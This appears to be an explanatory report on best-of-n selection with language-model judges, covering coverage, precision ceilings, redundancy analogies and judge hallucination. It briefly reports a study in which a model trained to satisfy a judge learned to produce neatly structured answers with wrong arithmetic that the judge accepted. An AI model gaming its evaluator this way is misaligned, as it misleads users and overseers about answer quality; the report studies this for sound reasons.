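# Single-judge failure in best-of-n selection with language models

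## How best-of-n selection uses a judge

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model, the generator, by having it write n separate answers to the same prompt. A selector then picks one of these candidates for the user. The selector usually relies on a second model, the judge, which scores the candidates, ranks them, or accepts or rejects each one. The judge can be a general-purpose language model working from written instructions, another copy of the generator, or a reward model, which is trained to output only a score. Many papers call the judge a "verifier".

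Best-of-n selection is a kind of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation when a trained model answers. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides test-time scaling into a sequential form, where one model reasons for longer or revises its own work, and a parallel form, where a model writes several solutions and a verifier or a rule chooses among them. Best-of-n selection is parallel. Some parallel systems merge answers instead of choosing one. vLLM's *Micro-Agent* (2026), a post from an open-source project for running language models, describes a pattern in which several models respond and a judge and a "finalizer" turn their responses into a new answer. Best-of-n selection instead gives the user one of the n candidates unchanged, so if all n are wrong, the user gets a wrong answer or none.

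### One question, four candidates

Suppose a user asks how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5. The correct answer is 15. An easy slip is to allow a zero in the first place, which lets in "numbers" such as 023 and gives 21. The generator answers four times, and the judge gives each candidate a verdict and a score from 1 to 20:

| Candidate | Final answer | Verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
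| A | 15 | accept | 17 |
| B | 21 | accept | 14 |
| C | 21 | reject | 9 |
| D | 14 | reject | 4 |

B and C reach the same wrong number, but the judge reads the working as well as the result, and B's working happens to look more convincing.

The four answers differ because a language model's text is generated one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, with some randomness. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this as the ordinary reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so n runs would give nearly identical answers, which is useless for selection.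 Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) therefore sampled at a positive temperature in *Large Language Monkeys*. One different token early on can change the rest of a solution. In the example, it may affect whether the working ever mentions the leading zero.

### What the judge reads and what it returns

The judge receives the question and one or more candidates, but usually not the correct answer, since a system that already had it would have no reason to generate candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt it uses. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert reviewer, lists the evaluation criteria, states the task and gives two candidates without indicating which is right. The model must analyze both and then rate the correctness of each from 1 to 20, where 10 means borderline.

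Candidates can be much longer than an answer to a counting puzzle. In one task that Kwok and colleagues examined, an AI agent had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and still returned the same results. Two candidate runs each produced a faster query. In one, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the other, the agent never checked the new query against the real database and built a new database instead. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that difference in the records of the two runs.

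*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes a judge as taking one item, a pair or a list, with or without a reference answer, and returning a label, a score or a ranking, sometimes with an explanation. In best-of-n selection, the judge usually accepts or rejects each candidate, scores each one, or compares two candidates. The judge in *SWE-Lego* (2026), a software repair system, returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a patch is to fix the reported problem.

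Pairwise comparisons have to be combined to pick a winner. Comparing every pair takes n(n−1)/2 calls to the judge, or 120 for 16 candidates. Kwok and colleagues reduce this number with a tournament. The judge first compares each candidate with its two neighbors in a random ring, once with the candidate in the first position of the prompt and once in the second, because models tend to favor one position. The judge then compares the leaders of that round with every other candidate. With three leaders, 16 candidates need 58 comparisons.

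Two numbers describe how often a judge errs. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct candidates that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. A perfect judge would have rates of 100% and 0%. A judge that accepts everything also has a true acceptance rate of 100%, so that rate means little without the false acceptance rate.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated both rates from published verdicts by eight language-model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. These rates also depend on which model wrote the answers, so anyone who changes the generator has to measure them again. Iyengar found that for 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a large Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often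 than wrong answers from a small one.

### From verdicts to a single answer

Accept-then-pick selection returns a random candidate from those the judge accepts, or nothing if the judge accepts none. In the example, the judge accepts A and B, so the user has an even chance of getting 15 or 21. Top-score selection returns the candidate with the highest score, which is A in the example, so the user gets 15. If several candidates tie for the highest score, the system can pick one of them at random, as in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026).

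A threshold turns scores into verdicts. In the example, a threshold of 10 lets A and B through, and a threshold of 16 would leave only A. A strict threshold can lower the success rate when there are few candidates. Iyengar tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which the model must write a patch that passes hidden tests. A single attempt with no judge resolved 32.5% of the issues. Requiring a judge's score of at least 0.5 lowered that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and there was no second attempt.

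Accept-then-pick selection depends on the average quality of the candidates the judge accepts, while top-score selection depends on whether the highest-scoring candidates are correct. Neither rule is better everywhere. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that taking the top candidate on a score pooled from many weaker verifiers gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time, against about 81% for accept-then-pick selection with the language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same top-score rule reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from accept-then-pick selection with a single judge call per candidate.

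Candidates can also be selected without a judge, by an answer vote that returns the most common final answer. In the example, the vote returns 21, which is wrong. Voting works when correct solutions agree and wrong answers vary, but it fails when many candidates make the same mistake. It also needs answers short enough to match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, whereas two correct programs will rarely have identical text. Iyengar tested voting on MATH, a larger collection of competition problems, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. He reports that voting levels off near 43% accuracy, although with enough samples the model produces at least one correct answer to 98% of the problems.

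A judge can do better than a vote. Anthropic tested both on GPQA in *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% with a trained scoring model and the computation of 256 samples, and its results kept improving beyond the limits of voting. The gain depends heavily on the judge. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a reward model trained to check mathematical steps raised a Llama model's accuracy from 77% to 87%, while a general-purpose Mistral model in the same role raised it by only 1%.

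### Two systems that select with a model

Anthropic described one such system when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. For its "high compute" result on SWE-bench Verified, the company sampled several attempts at each issue in parallel and discarded patches that broke the visible tests in the repository. An internal scoring model then chose among the remaining patches. This raised the score from 77.2% to 82.0%. Filtering with the visible tests contributed to the gain, so it does not measure the effect of the scoring model alone.

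The code editor Cursor added a judge in version 2.2, released in December 2025. A user can set several agents to work on the same task, and when all of them have finished, the editor evaluates the runs, recommends one and explains the choice in a comment. According to a reply on Cursor's forum, the judge analyzes the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to confirm that the solution is correct, but doesn't specifically optimize for code size, style or cost. This is looser than pure best-of-n selection because the user can disagree with the recommendation.

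### Choosing, measuring and training

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists three uses for LLM judges: selecting responses when a model is in use, evaluating models, and supplying preference signals during training. Evidence from one use does not automatically apply to another. This report covers selection, where the judge's verdict decides which answer the user gets.

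A judge grading a benchmark is often given the correct answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes grading SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, with a template that has slots for the question, the correct answer and the model's response. Matching a response to a known answer is far easier than working out whether the response is true without one. A benchmark also averages over many questions to compare whole models. Landesberg notes that a judge whose scores agree well with the truth overall may suit that purpose and still be poor at picking the best of several candidates for one prompt.

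Training uses the judge's verdict as a reward and adjusts the model to earn more of it. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common version in which the judge reads the query, the model's output and one criterion, then returns true or false, and each "true" earns a set number of points. Other training setups also give the judge the correct answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, for example, reuses the SimpleQA template and gives a reward of 1 only for a response the judge marks correct. It warns that weaker judges may pass wrong answers that are excessively long, which rewards the model for producing them. A judge's mistake in training can therefore affect every later answer, while a mistake in selection leaves the generator unchanged but reaches one user immediately.

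### Coverage

The case for generating many candidates rests on coverage, the probability that at least one of the n candidates is correct. Let p be the probability that a single candidate is correct. A single candidate is then wrong with probability 1 − p. If the candidates are independent, the probability that all n are wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

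If each candidate independently has probability p = 0.3 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct, called coverage, is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%, with four candidates and 99.7% with sixteen. A perfect judge would achieve a success rate equal to coverage, but a real judge's errors limit it to a lower rate.

Brown and colleagues measured coverage by drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem, counting the correct ones, and computing the chance that a random subset of a given size contains at least one of them. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench's software issues, coverage for an open model from DeepSeek rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Kwok and colleagues pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of agents working at a command line, and found at least one success on 98.9% of the tasks.

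The formula overestimates coverage when p is an average over questions of differing difficulty. For example, a generator might have a 60% chance of answering correctly on each try for half the questions in a test and no chance for the rest. The average p is 0.3, so the formula gives 99.7% coverage for sixteen candidates, but the actual coverage is about 50%. Tries at the same question are correlated across such a test, because a first failure makes it more likely that the question is one of the impossible ones and that the next try will fail too.

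Real data look much like this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average MATH problem 27% of the time, which by the formula implies 96% coverage at ten tries. Iyengar found that actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems in the sample. Adding a different generator helps less than expected, because Google's Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems. On 38 of the 128, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Coding agents show the same pattern, as 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of the 175 systems that Iyengar examined.

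## Why more candidates do not remove the judge's errors

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops a whole system, however many spares the other parts have. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a standard for military hardware, calls such a part a "single failure point". Its definition also requires that neither redundancy (spare parts that do the same job) nor an alternative procedure makes up for the failure.

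Best-of-n selection has n candidates in parallel and one judge in series with them, like several pumps that send water through one valve. Suppose there are three pumps, each works 90% of the time, independently of the others, and one working pump is enough. At least one pump works 99.9% of the time. If the valve works 95% of the time, water arrives 0.999 × 0.95 = 94.9% of the time. A hundred pumps would raise that only to 95%.

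Adding candidates does not remove the judge's errors, because the same judge selects among all of them. NASA's notes on failure tolerance in space systems warn that redundancy alone is not enough. Backups of the same design can all fail under conditions that nobody anticipated. Backups of different designs reduce that risk, but they can still all fail if their power runs through one conduit. Sixteen candidates from one generator resemble backups of the same design, and the judge resembles the shared conduit.

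### The voter in a redundant computer

Computer engineers have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1960s. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a circuit do the same computation and a voting circuit passes on the majority output. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much this helps. If each copy works with probability R and the copies fail independently, the majority is right when all three work or exactly two do:

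R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

If three copies each work 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote with a perfect voter gives a system that works 97.2% of the time. The voting circuit is in series with the copies, so its own reliability multiplies that figure. A voter that works 99.9% of the time lowers the system's reliability to 97.1%, and one that works 90% of the time lowers it to 87.5%, which is worse than one copy with no voter.

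Lyons and Vanderkulk considered 99.9% a reasonable reliability for a voting circuit over one or two hundred hours of operation. They triplicated the voters anyway, so that one faulty voter would not necessarily stop the computer, but the voters still limited its reliability. In their calculation, a computer without redundancy would survive its mission only 37% of the time. Dividing it into more and smaller triplicated modules could bring that figure as close to 100% as desired if the voters were perfect. With 99.9% voters, reliability peaks at 98.8% with about 1,000 modules and then falls, because every added module brings more voters that can fail. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, still warn that a single voter can become a single point of failure for the whole system unless designers add self-checking logic or extra voters.

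Many hardware designers accept a single voter because it only has to check whether signals match, which makes it much simpler than the circuits it serves. A judge has to work out whether a solution is right, which can be about as hard as writing one, and the judges that Iyengar measured on MATH-500 accepted half of the wrong answers. The judge's task is also harder because best-of-n selection is supposed to succeed with one correct candidate out of sixteen, whereas triple modular redundancy needs two good copies out of three. A majority rule would reject that one candidate, so the judge has to recognize that it is correct.

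### Three claims behind the argument

The argument that one judge is a single point of failure depends on three claims, each of which needs some qualification: every answer passes through the judge, the judge's error on one candidate does not shrink when the system generates others, and no later step catches the judge's mistakes. If all three hold, extra candidates can make up for the generator's failures but not for the judge's.

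The judge decides between right and wrong answers only when the pool contains both, and larger pools contain both more often. If all the candidates are correct, any pick is correct, and if they all give the same wrong answer, the judge can at best withhold it. For a generator that is right 30% of the time on a prompt, a pool of four is mixed 75% of the time and a pool of sixteen 99.7% of the time. For a generator that is right 99% of the time, the figures are 4% and 15%. A weak judge therefore causes few errors when the generator rarely errs, though its influence still grows with n.

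Selection can also fail without any misjudgment. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) examined programming runs in which five models each wrote several attempts and then had to name one to submit. In 81 runs, at least one attempt was correct but the system did not submit it. The model selected an incorrect attempt in 17 of these runs. The other 64 contained no valid choice, in some cases perhaps because the run ended before the selection step. For one model, MiniMax, falling back to a non-empty attempt recovered nine submissions. This fallback takes almost no extra computation, but it can't help when the judge names the wrong candidate.

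A judge that scores candidates one at a time receives the same text for candidate B whether the pool holds two candidates or two hundred. If it wrongly accepts B's working, adding candidates will not change that verdict, and repeated calls to the judge often repeat the mistake. A judge that compares candidates may catch an error that looked harmless in isolation, because a rival solution can expose it. Some evidence for this comes from *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), which found that with 8 and 16 candidates, gains from majority voting were slowing while gains from pairwise comparison were speeding up, although pairwise comparison was still less accurate overall.

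A larger pool can make the judge's task harder even if its error on each candidate stays the same. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a test of judges for AI research agents, found that judges were less accurate when a verified run had to outscore four to seven flawed runs than when they scored it against only one. The drop was smaller when judges assessed final reports than when they assessed the steps an agent had taken. However, each of these pools held only one good run, whereas a real pool usually gains correct candidates along with wrong ones as n grows.

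Whether anything catches the judge's error later depends on the system's design. A Cursor user can reject the judge's recommendation, and a programmer can run the selected patch before merging it. Designers can also restrict the judge's authority beforehand. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that a selector using the same judge scores went from 10 points below a majority vote to the best of those tested when only the rule for which candidates were admissible changed. The claim that nothing later catches the error applies in full to a system that sends the judge's pick straight to a user who cannot check it.

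### The precision ceiling

Best-of-n selection succeeds when a correct candidate exists and the selector picks one. Iyengar writes this as a product:

success = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the selector picks one, given that one exists).

The first factor is coverage, which rises towards 100% if the generator has any chance of solving the prompt. The second depends on the judge's true and false acceptance rates. Take a generator that is right with probability p = 0.3 and a judge that accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates there will be, on average, 27 correct ones that the judge accepts, 3 correct ones that it rejects, 14 wrong ones that it accepts and 56 wrong ones that it rejects. Let a be the probability that a candidate is correct and the judge accepts it, and let s be the probability that the judge accepts a candidate at all:

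a = true acceptance rate × p = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27

s = a + false acceptance rate × (1 − p) = 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41.

Under accept-then-pick selection, two things have to go right. The judge must accept something, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. The random pick among the accepted candidates must then be correct, and that has probability a/s, however many candidates the judge accepted. So

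success = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n).

As n grows, (1 − s)^n approaches zero and the success rate approaches a/s, the precision ceiling. In the example, this ceiling is 0.27/0.41, or 66%.

| Candidates | Coverage | User gets a correct answer | User gets a wrong answer | User gets nothing | Chance of a correct pick when one exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 14% | 59% | 90% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% | 22% | 35% | 84% |
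| 4 | 76% | 58% | 30% | 12% | 76% |
| 8 | 94% | 65% | 34% | 1% | 69% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 34% | under 0.1% | 66% |

More candidates help at first, with success more than doubling between one candidate and four. The judge's errors set a ceiling on success regardless of n, but a system with two or four candidates may be well below it. By sixteen candidates, coverage is almost complete and success has stopped rising. This is because each extra candidate makes it more likely that a correct one exists but also gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong one, as the last column shows.

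The share of prompts for which the user gets a wrong answer also rises, from 14% with one candidate to 34% with sixteen. The judge often rejects a single candidate, which leaves the user with no answer. When it has sixteen to choose from, it nearly always accepts one, and about a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. This increase in wrong answers could matter more than the gain in success where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, as in medical advice.

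Iyengar's proof of the formula, which also covers several generators, assigns each candidate a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Picking an accepted candidate at random is then the same as picking the first accepted one to arrive. A candidate that arrives at time u wins and is correct if it is correct, the judge accepts it, and the judge accepts none that arrived earlier. Each of the other n − 1 candidates has probability su of arriving earlier and being accepted. Summing over candidates and arrival times gives the integral of n·a·(1 − su)^(n−1) from u = 0 to 1, which equals (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^n). With several generators, each has its own a and s inside the integral.

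### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling is easier to understand in terms of odds, the number of correct candidates for each wrong one. The judge multiplies the generator's odds by the ratio of its acceptance rates:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × (true acceptance rate / false acceptance rate).

In the example, the odds that a generated candidate is correct are 3 to 7, and acceptance by the judge multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Raising the ceiling to 95% with the same generator and true acceptance rate would require cutting the false acceptance rate from 20% to about 2%. Raising the true acceptance rate to 100% would lift the ceiling only from 66% to 68%. The ceiling is 100% only if the judge never accepts a wrong candidate.

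Harder prompts have much lower ceilings. If the generator is right 1% of the time, the same judge has a ceiling of 4%, even though a thousand candidates would almost certainly include a correct one. Generating many candidates seems most attractive for prompts like these. With the MATH-500 judges' average rates of 93% and 51%, the multiplier is only 1.8, and a generator that is right 30% of the time has a ceiling of 44%.

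When the pool is small, a judge with a low false acceptance rate can do nearly as well as one that never accepts a wrong answer. Iyengar shows that accepting wrong candidates lowers the success rate by at most n times the false acceptance rate. With sixteen candidates and a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the loss is at most 1.6 percentage points.

The formula also implies that a system can stop generating once the judge accepts one candidate, because further candidates do not change the chance of a correct pick, which stays at a/s. Iyengar tested this in a simulation on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with acceptance rates measured from the problems' public tests. Stopping at the first accepted program for each problem gave about the same success as generating the full number and used 5–25% less computation. Using the saved computation on problems that still had no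 accepted program raised success by 0.56 points on average.

All of this assumes that, for a given prompt, the candidates are independent and so are the judge's verdicts on them. That is reasonable if the software samples each candidate separately and the judge reads each one alone, but it doesn't hold if later candidates build on earlier ones or the judge compares them. Iyengar also notes that the formula leaves out dependence from duplicate or near-duplicate answers, which could bias its predictions, especially for large n.

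A judge's error rates can also vary between prompts. Suppose a judge with an overall false acceptance rate of 20% accepts no wrong answers on half the prompts and 40% of wrong answers on the rest. With the other figures unchanged, the two ceilings are 100% and 49%. Their average is 75%, well above the 66% that the pooled rate implies. The formula therefore has to be applied to each prompt's own rates before the results are averaged. In Iyengar's data on coding agents, where the judge was more lenient on easy issues, using separate rates for each issue cut the average forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

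That forecast is also the better test of whether the ceiling exists in practice. Iyengar predicted success with up to 16 patches per issue from a few labelled attempts. A power law fitted to the same attempts, which doesn't assume that judge errors impose a ceiling, missed by 6.70 points on average. With a simulated judge and 8,192 candidates, the formula missed by 1.9 points and the power law by 7.6, but that judge followed the formula's assumptions, so the result is weaker evidence about real judges.

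### The limit when the highest score wins

As the pool grows, the winning score approaches the highest score the judge ever gives. The accuracy of top-score selection therefore approaches the fraction of candidates with that score that are correct. The average precision of all the candidates the judge would accept does not set this limit, because top-score selection ignores most of them.

Suppose the judge gives its top mark of 20 to 10% of correct candidates and 2% of wrong ones. With p = 0.3, 3% of all candidates are correct and score 20, while 1.4% are wrong and score 20. As the pool grows, the success rate approaches 3/4.4, or 68%. If the judge also gave a 20 to 10% of wrong candidates, the limit would be 30%, the same as choosing at random, even if its lower scores separated right from wrong perfectly. The success rate can approach its limit slowly. In the first case, a pool of sixteen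 has only about a 50% chance of containing a 20, and it takes about a hundred candidates to raise that chance to 99%.

To calculate the success rate for any n, Iyengar takes each possible score and multiplies the probability that it is the highest in the pool by the share of candidates with that score that are correct. He then adds up the products. Ties do not affect the calculation as long as the system breaks them at random. If candidates with the highest scores are correct less often than those scoring just below them, the success rate can fall as n grows.

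This limit is hard to estimate because it depends on candidates with extreme scores, and a small sample contains too few of them for a good prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar's forecast for top-score selection was about 5 points too high when it used the observed spread of the highest scores, and about 7 points too low when it used a bell curve instead. A plain power law predicted better than the formula here, with an average error of 1.6 points compared with 3.3.

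### The gap on real tasks

In the best-known measurement of the gap, from 2024, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and tried three ways of choosing among them: an answer vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by that model's scores. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%. The 43% plateau that Iyengar reports for the answer vote comes from the same samples.

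A vote uses no judge, so a judge cannot cause its plateau. The vote stalls because an occasional correct solution does not change which answer is most common. In the example of the three-digit numbers, if the generator writes 21 on 40% of its tries and 15 on 30%, a larger vote only makes 21 more certain to win. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) makes this point generally: coverage depends on what the model could ever produce, while a vote depends on whether the model's most common answer is correct. The bottleneck is therefore selection in general, not only selection by a judge, though the reward model in the 2024 experiment was a judge and also stalled.

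Selection accuracy stalled even though there were well-reasoned solutions to find. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers to grade-school word problems from GSM8K and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved. A better judge could have used that reasoning to pick correct answers. However, GSM8K is easier than MATH, and the generator and reward model are now old, so the size of the gap measured in 2024 is a poor guide to current systems.

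Newer models have not closed the gap between coverage and selection accuracy in general. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on coding and tool-use tasks with up to 16 candidates. Coverage kept rising, but selection accuracy stayed below it whether the models voted, scored candidates individually or compared them in pairs, or GPT-5 chose. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (November 2026) reports that the gap widens with the number of candidates for a recent method in which a model checks its own answers. It attributes part of the gap to "residual bias", meaning errors that persist however much computation the judge uses. Its own method, SCORPIO, improves selection but leaves some of that bias.

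The gap between a model's choices and a perfect judge's can also be small. In one set of 60 tasks in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, a model labelled Flash produced a correct candidate for 54 tasks and chose a correct one for 52 of those, or 96% of what a perfect judge could have achieved. The five models in that comparison together chose a correct answer from 185 of 292 pools, while a vote among three answers would have given 182 correct answers. A judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers always imposes a precision ceiling, but the ceiling can be too high to matter on tasks that suit both generator and judge.

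### Different generators need a better selector

Drawing candidates from several models can raise coverage if the models fail on different prompts, but it can also lower the precision ceiling. Suppose half the candidates come from the generator with p = 0.3 and half from a weaker one with p = 0.1, and the judge treats both alike. By the success formula, the ceiling falls from 66% to 53%. On a prompt that the first generator can never solve, however, the same mixture raises the ceiling from zero to 19%. Whether mixing helps depends on how often the weaker model succeeds where the stronger one cannot. On MATH, Iyengar found that combining Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 expected if the models failed independently.

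Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe the same trade-off for open-ended tasks, where candidates are better or worse instead of right or wrong. Their model places the selector on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 it does no better than a random pick, so the user gets the average quality of the candidates, M. At 1 it always finds the best candidate, whose expected quality is O. With selector quality σ, the expected result is

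σO + (1 − σ)M.

Now compare a mixed team with the strongest model on its own, which has average quality B. If the team's average is below B and its best candidate is above B, the team wins only when σ exceeds

σ* = (B − M)/(O − M).

For example, suppose the strong model averages 7 points out of 10, the team averages 6 and the team's best candidate averages 8. The threshold is (7 − 6)/(8 − 6) = 0.5, so the mixed team does worse than the strong model alone if the selector covers less than half the distance between a random pick and a perfect one. Adding another generator that raised the best candidate's average to 8.4 but lowered the team's average to 5.5 would improve the team's result only if selector quality were above 0.56.

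Maryanskyy and colleagues acknowledge that the straight line between M and O is an assumption. They tested its predictions on 42 tasks in seven categories, including coding, ethics, summarization and creative writing. Each team wrote three candidates. A panel of three models (Claude Sonnet, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3p2) compared the final output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. In the first three rows of the table, the same panel had also selected that output, so Maryanskyy and colleagues repeated the comparison with two judges that had taken no part in selection.

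| Generators | How the system produced its output | Win rate, original panel | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel picks a candidate | 81% | 61% |
| Opus three times | Panel picks a candidate | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel picks a candidate | 93% | 73% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The generators vote for a candidate | 50% | 51% |
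| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet merges the candidates | 18% | 31% |

The same three generators did well when a panel chose among their answers, no better than a single Opus answer when a vote decided, and badly when a model merged their work. This fits the idea that the usefulness of variety depends on the selector. Independent judges ranked the set-ups in nearly the same order, but the three main differences between set-ups shrank by 53–67%, so much of the original advantage came from judges approving their own choices. There was also no human evaluation. The only single-model comparison was with Opus, so GPT-5.4 or Gemini by itself might have done as well as the mixed team.

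Independent judges called every comparison for the team of three Opus copies a tie, and Maryanskyy and colleagues conclude that repeated samples from one model give a selector almost nothing to choose between. That may hold for essays and policy memos at one temperature setting, but it does not hold for mathematics and code, where samples from one model differ in correctness and the gains from selecting among them can be large. The advantage from replacing GPT-5.4 with the weaker Claude Haiku is also tentative, since it was not one of the planned comparisons and the swap changed both the strength of the team and its mix of companies.

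The judges in the original panel differed widely on the team of Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The team's selected outputs had a win rate over the single Opus answer of 96% with Claude Sonnet as judge, 76% with GPT-5-mini and 60% with DeepSeek-V3p2. A designer who had tested the system with only one of these judges could have concluded that mixing generators was very effective or barely worthwhile, depending on which judge they used.

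## When the judge believes something false

A judge hallucinates when it accepts or prefers a candidate because of a claim that is false or unsupported by the judge's input. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, calls this "evaluation hallucination" and warns that errors can reinforce each other when models both write and judge. Saying that a judge "believes" a claim is shorthand for saying that it keeps giving the verdicts that would be right if the claim were true.

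*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges and found that ratings of the same response changed from run to run. Averaging several calls reduces this random error, but a false belief can persist across calls. In the counting puzzle, a judge that treats 023 as a three-digit number will tend to accept 21 however many times the system calls it.

Unlike a bias towards style, such as a preference for long or confident answers, a false belief still affects the judgement after the candidate is rewritten in plainer words. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model to satisfy a judge, and the model learned to write cleanly structured answers with wrong arithmetic that the judge accepted. These answers were shorter on average than the wrong answers the judge had accepted before training.

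False beliefs are especially harmful in selection because they can make the judge accept wrong candidates more often than correct ones. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and the generator answers 15 on 30% of its tries, 21 on 40% and something else on the rest. A judge that mistakenly allows the leading zero might accept 90% of the 21s, 10% of the 15s and 20% of the others. Out of 100 candidates, it would accept 3 correct ones and 42 wrong ones, so the precision ceiling is 3/45, or about 7%. Picking a candidate at random would give a correct answer 30% of the time.

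### From a false claim to a returned answer

*When the Judge Should Not Decide* illustrates the problem with an invented example. A user asks for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 FIFA World Cup, and a candidate reasons in three steps: Qatar hosted the tournament, the capital of Qatar is Dubai, so the answer is Dubai. The third step follows from the second, but the second is false because Qatar's capital is Doha. Dubai is in the United Arab Emirates.

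Suppose another candidate answers Doha in one blunt sentence. The judge sees that each step in the Dubai chain leads to the next, but it either doesn't check the geography or gets it wrong too. It gives the chain 17 out of 20 and the Doha answer 15. The selector receives only the two scores, so it returns Dubai.

A single overall score doesn't show whether an answer contains a factual error. Suppose a judge rates logic, clarity and factual support out of 10 and reports the average. A fluent chain of reasoning with a false premise might get 10, 10 and 1, and a clumsy but accurate answer might get 6, 5 and 10. Both average 7, so the judge would report the same score for each. Many judges never write down separate ratings, so nobody can recover them afterwards.

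*When the Judge Should Not Decide* calls this merging of logical validity and factual support "conflation" and defines it for a single reasoning step s. Let R(s) be the judge's score for the step, and let f(s | d) measure how far a retrieved document d supports it, from −1 for contradiction through 0 for neutral to +1 for full support. A score is conflated if some step satisfies both

R(s) ≥ δ and max f(s | d) ≤ η,

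where the maximum runs over all the retrieved documents, δ is above 0 and at most 1, and η is negative. In words, the step scores well although even the most favourable document contradicts it. For the Dubai step the example uses δ = 0.85 and η = −0.8.

This definition is narrower than it looks. If one retrieved document is irrelevant, its support value of 0 lifts the maximum above η, and the Dubai step no longer counts as conflated. The definition also excludes claims that the documents neither support nor contradict, though a judge that relies on such a claim is still hallucinating. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* also argues that a judge without documents has nothing in its input that distinguishes a supported step from a fluent unsupported one. This is true, but a model may have learned in training that Doha is the capital. The judge is at risk of error when it has not learned the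 relevant fact, or has learned it but fails to use it.

### Where the false belief comes from

Some judges lack the information they need. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither background knowledge nor a reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 test pairs. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's success on sound and faulty items, so guessing would give 0.5. Giving the judge the relevant knowledge raised the figure to 0.852, and giving it a reference answer instead raised it to 0.919. A selection system has no reference answer to give the judge, but it can often supply the knowledge.

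An incomplete record can leave a judge worse off than no record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether four judges could spot answers that cited a document after a newer one had replaced it. The judges caught nearly every such answer when they had a correct record of replacements. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, every judge caught fewer of the answers those entries covered than it had with the texts alone. The experiment does not establish why, and it covers one collection of documents.

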